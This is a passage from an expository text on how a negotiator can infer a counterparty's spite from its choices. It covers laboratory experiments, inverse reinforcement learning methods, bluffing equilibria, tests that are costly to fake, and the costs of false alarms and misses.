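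In simulations with 24 choices, the inferred weight on the other party's payoff correlated at 0.89 with the true weight. For the most erratic choosers, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.84. These results are encouraging for a patient observer, but the payoffs in these games varied at random, and a negotiator rarely sees such a varied set of choices.

The choices must also be ones that a hostile player and a selfish player would make differently. In one experiment, 83 people predicted the behaviour of four programmed characters, including a selfish one and a competitive one with b = −1. These two characters behaved identically on six of the eight kinds of choice. They differed only when both players' payoffs would rise or fall together and the other player's would change by more. The competitive character gave up 2 points to cost the other player 4, and turned down 2 points if the other player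 would gain 4.

A model with graded beliefs fitted the participants' predictions much better than any of over 15,000 models in which observers sort others into a few types. People seem to judge each other on a finer scale than the three types that are convenient for a calculation like the one from Levine's population.

In a second experiment, 73 students took turns choosing and predicting. Stanley and colleagues estimated separate weights for a person's own payoff, the other person's payoff, envy and guilt. The table compares choosers' average preferences with what predictors expected before seeing any choices. The values of w are approximate because they ignore the exponents that make large differences count for more or less in the model.

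| | Choosers' preferences | Predictors' expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Envy (α) | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Guilt (β) | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| w when behind | 0.04 | −0.09 |
| w when ahead | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Predictors overestimated how hostile choosers would be. They expected choosers to strongly dislike being behind and slightly enjoy being ahead, but the average chooser hardly minded being behind and often gave something up to reduce their own lead. If negotiators start with similar expectations, they will tend to infer spite that isn't there.

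In Stanley and colleagues' individual estimates, a third of choosers had a negative weight on the other person's payoff. The researchers count this as spite or sadism and argue that earlier models were too simple to detect it. But this weight is only one part of w in their model. Someone with a weight of −0.1 and a β of 0.3 still benefits the other person when ahead, so this third must include people who are not unconditionally spiteful.

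Other features of the experiment could have inflated the figure. The students knew they might meet again, so some harmful choices may have been retaliation or deterrence, as the researchers acknowledge. They had eight seconds for each decision and received course credit instead of money. About 11% appeared to want less for themselves, which the researchers interpret as masochism or self-sacrifice, but careless answers would look the same. Individual estimates were noisy. In simulations with 60 choices per person, the correlation between true and estimated values was 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt.

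### When the observer does not know what the opponent wants

The payoffs in laboratory experiments are known, but in business an observer may not know what the counterparty wants for itself. For example, a firm that buys up all of a scarce component may need the parts, or it may want a rival to go without them.

In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) address this problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. They assume that an agent values its own goals plus b times the average success of the others in its group. The observer knows neither the goals nor b.

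An observer can provably recover b exactly by watching each agent in two groups whose members behave differently enough. This works because an agent's own goals stay the same when its partners change, but the actions that help or harm those partners do not. For example, if a firm buys up a component that its rival needs, and also buys it up in a market where no rival needs it, the firm probably wants the parts.

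The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly how the agents behave and that, apart from random error, they choose the best responses to each other. For limited data, Villin and Dimitrakakis developed a method that first estimates how each agent tends to act in each situation, then searches for goals and values of b under which those actions would be nearly optimal.

The method was tested on simulated agents, with error in b measured on a scale where random guessing scores 1. In randomly generated three-player games, the error was 0.35 with data from one group and 0.02 with the same total amount of data from four groups. In a simulated kitchen where three slightly hostile cooks worked in pairs, the error fell from 0.076 to 0.008 when the method had data from all three pairs.

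Confusing goals with hostility also caused problems in the kitchen. The researchers used the inferred goals to build an artificial cook meant to help its partner. When the goals came from an older method, making the cook more altruistic did not help the partner and sometimes hurt them.

In the random games, the method had 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, which is more data than a negotiator could collect. Villin and Dimitrakakis also assume that agents know each other's goals and have the same b towards everyone, however others treat them. That leaves out envy and revenge, so an agent that harmed only those who had wronged it would not fit the model. But a negotiator can use the basic idea by asking how the counterparty has behaved with other partners, especially those with different interests.

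### An opponent who wants to seem spiteful

These methods all assume that opponents do not choose their actions to mislead the observer. Negotiators often have a reason to mislead, because a reputation for spite can win concessions.

In the earlier example, A and B divide a pie of 10, and a fight leaves each with an expected 3. B offers 3 to an A it thinks is selfish and 5 to one it thinks is spiteful (b = −1). Suppose they will divide a second pie later, and B offers 3.5 of the first. A spiteful A refuses. A selfish A loses 0.5 by refusing, but gains 2 on the second pie if the refusal convinces B that A is spiteful. Bluffing is therefore worthwhile for a selfish A if the chance of convincing B is above 25%.

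How much B should infer from a refusal depends on how many selfish opponents bluff. Suppose B initially thinks there is a 1/3 chance that A is spiteful. If no selfish A bluffed, a refusal would prove spite and B would offer 5 next time, so a selfish A would gain by bluffing. If every selfish A bluffed, B would learn nothing from a refusal and would offer 3 again, so bluffing would be a waste.

In equilibrium, half of selfish opponents bluff by refusing, so a refusal is only weak evidence of spite, though it would be proof if nobody bluffed. It raises the probability of spite from 1/3 to 1/2, where B does equally well by offering 3 or 5. After a refusal, B offers 5 a quarter of the time, just often enough for a bluff to break even.

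Macé and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which others see an AI system as less spiteful and offer it worse deals. They expect this effect to be small because other agents may not know what determines the system's preferences, or may have committed to a bargaining strategy before learning anything about the system. The same two obstacles would limit what a bluffer can gain by seeming hostile.

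### An opponent who wants to hide its spite

Seeming spiteful is a bad idea if the other side can leave. Suppose B has another buyer who would pay 6. B will negotiate with A if it thinks A is selfish, because it expects to keep 7, but it will leave if it thinks A is spiteful, because it could then keep only 5.

If B leaves, A gets nothing and B gets 6, an outcome a spiteful A values at −6. If B stays, gives up the other buyer and offers 3, A can refuse and fight. Each side then expects 3, an outcome A values at 0. A spiteful A therefore does better by seeming selfish until B has given up the other buyer.

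Good behaviour early in a relationship is weak evidence against spite that waits for an opportunity, because a patient spiteful party would act like a friendly one. In the joy-of-destruction experiments, destruction rose when victims could not identify or punish the culprit, which suggests that some people do wait for one.

The negotiator should suspect that hostility is feigned when the counterparty expects concessions, and that goodwill is feigned when the counterparty needs the negotiator to stay.

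### Tests that are costly to fake

A test is hard to fake if the kind of opponent it is meant to screen out would lose more by passing it than it could gain. In the example with two pies, a selfish A loses only 0.5 by refusing an offer of 3.5, but 1.5 by refusing 4.5. Refusing 4.5 as a bluff is therefore worthwhile only if it has more than a 75% chance of success, which makes that refusal more convincing.

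Higher offers can miss milder spite, since an A with b = −0.5 accepts anything above 4.33 and so would accept 4.5. They also don't rule out bluffing. If many more pies follow, a reputation is worth more, and A can gain overall even by rejecting a large offer as a bluff.

B could instead remove the reward for bluffing. If the two sides fix the division of the second pie before they discuss the first, a refusal cannot win A anything later. A selfish A should then accept 3.5. If A still refuses, B can rule out a bluff aimed at the second pie. But A may be mistaken, envious, insulted or trying to impress someone else. To separate spite from envy and revenge, B still needs to see a choice A makes while ahead and unprovoked.

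Tests for hidden spite have to make the other player give something up to show goodwill. Gal and colleagues' program sometimes requested a favour when the other player was far ahead. In one game, a responder who would have had 170 points without a deal accepted 150 so that the proposer could have 70 instead of 45. Giving up 20 points to provide 25 requires a w above 0.44, unless the responder hopes for something in return. A selfish responder who did this to seem kind would lose 20 points, while for a spiteful one with b = −1 it would be as bad as losing 45.

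A refusal of such a favour reveals little, since selfish people refuse as well. A negotiator could separate selfish from spiteful counterparties by asking them to choose between two delivery dates that suit them equally well, after mentioning that one would be very inconvenient for the negotiator. A spiteful counterparty would prefer the inconvenient date, while a selfish one has no reason to prefer either. This test can detect even slight spite, but it is easy to fake because a spiteful counterparty loses no money by choosing the other date.

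Behaviour towards other partners is harder to fake, particularly if those partners do not share information. A bluffer would have to accept losses with each of them to build a reputation, and someone hiding spite would have to give up many chances to do harm. If the partners do share information, a bluffer can bluff them all with one public refusal.

Punishment is especially hard to interpret, because a negotiator may want a partner who punishes broken promises. A strategic punisher should care whether the offender or anyone else will learn from the punishment. Punishing in secret, or after the two parties' last dealing, is therefore better evidence of vengefulness than punishing in front of future partners. Macé and colleagues cite a review by Jackson and colleagues (2019), which found that people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. For AI systems, Macé and colleagues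 also suggest examining the reasoning behind a punishment, but they present this as future work.

### False alarms and misses

A negotiator who treats a selfish counterparty as spiteful makes a false alarm, and one who treats a spiteful counterparty as selfish makes a miss. Suppose a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. Treating the counterparty as spiteful is then the better choice if the probability of spite is above

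F / (F + M)

When B faces A over a single pie, a false alarm means offering 5 to someone who would have taken 3, and a miss means fighting for an expected 3 instead of keeping 5. Either error leaves B 2 worse off, so B should treat A as hostile when the probability of hostility is above one half. With Levine's population and no mistakes, one refusal of 7 out of 10 gives a probability of 0.57, so B should offer 5. B cannot check the rate of mistakes, yet assuming 10% instead of zero lowers the probability to 0.47, which means B should offer 3.

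If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, as it might be when a fight would be very destructive, the threshold falls to 0.1. In Levine's population, B should then treat everyone as spiteful even before any refusal. If only 1% of people are spiteful, B should still assume that a counterparty who has refused once is not spiteful.

A test is useful only if its result can change the decision. Suppose again that B thinks A is spiteful with probability 1/3. Without a test, B offers 3 and expects 5.67. The table shows how much B gains from tests that classify each type correctly at the stated rate.

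| Accuracy of the test | Value to B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0.07 |
| 60% | 0 |

If the test were 60% accurate, B would offer 3 whatever the result. Even a fairly accurate test is worth little here, so B should not risk much of the pie to run one.

So far, B has responded to suspected spite with a better offer. Many negotiators would instead make threats or withdraw concessions, which can make a false alarm appear correct. Suppose a negotiator initially puts the probability of spite at 0.20 and threatens the counterparty, who retaliates. If 90% of spiteful people but only 10% of others would do such harm unprovoked, a negotiator who ignores the effect of the threat may calculate that the probability of spite has risen to 0.69.

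That calculation ignores the threat. If 90% of ordinary people would also retaliate after being threatened, the retaliation is not evidence of spite, and the probability is still 0.20. A negotiator who believes the higher figure may make a harsher threat, provoke a stronger response and become more certain that the counterparty is spiteful. The counterparty, who sees only the threats, can reach the same conclusion about the negotiator. As in Rabin's model, two people who could have got on well end up hostile because each expected hostility.

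The negotiator can get better evidence by stopping the threats and perhaps apologising. If the counterparty then stops doing harm, even when it could do more with little loss to itself, the harm was more likely revenge than unconditional spite. If the harm continues, the negotiator learns less, because the counterparty may still resent the earlier threats.

Generous offers also hide false alarms. If B always offers 5, both types of A accept, and B never learns that a selfish A would have taken 3. The proposers who overestimated how much the most lenient group required made a similar mistake. They kept reaching agreements, so they had no sign that they were offering too much.

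B can correct this by occasionally making a lower offer. If the probability that A is spiteful is 0.57, an offer of 5 is best for a single pie. But if a second pie follows and A does not bluff, offering 3 on the first pie gains B about 0.6 on average. B saves 2 on each pie if A turns out to be selfish, and loses 2 once before returning to 5 if A is spiteful. However, if A realises that the low offer is a test, even a selfish A may refuse it to keep receiving 5.
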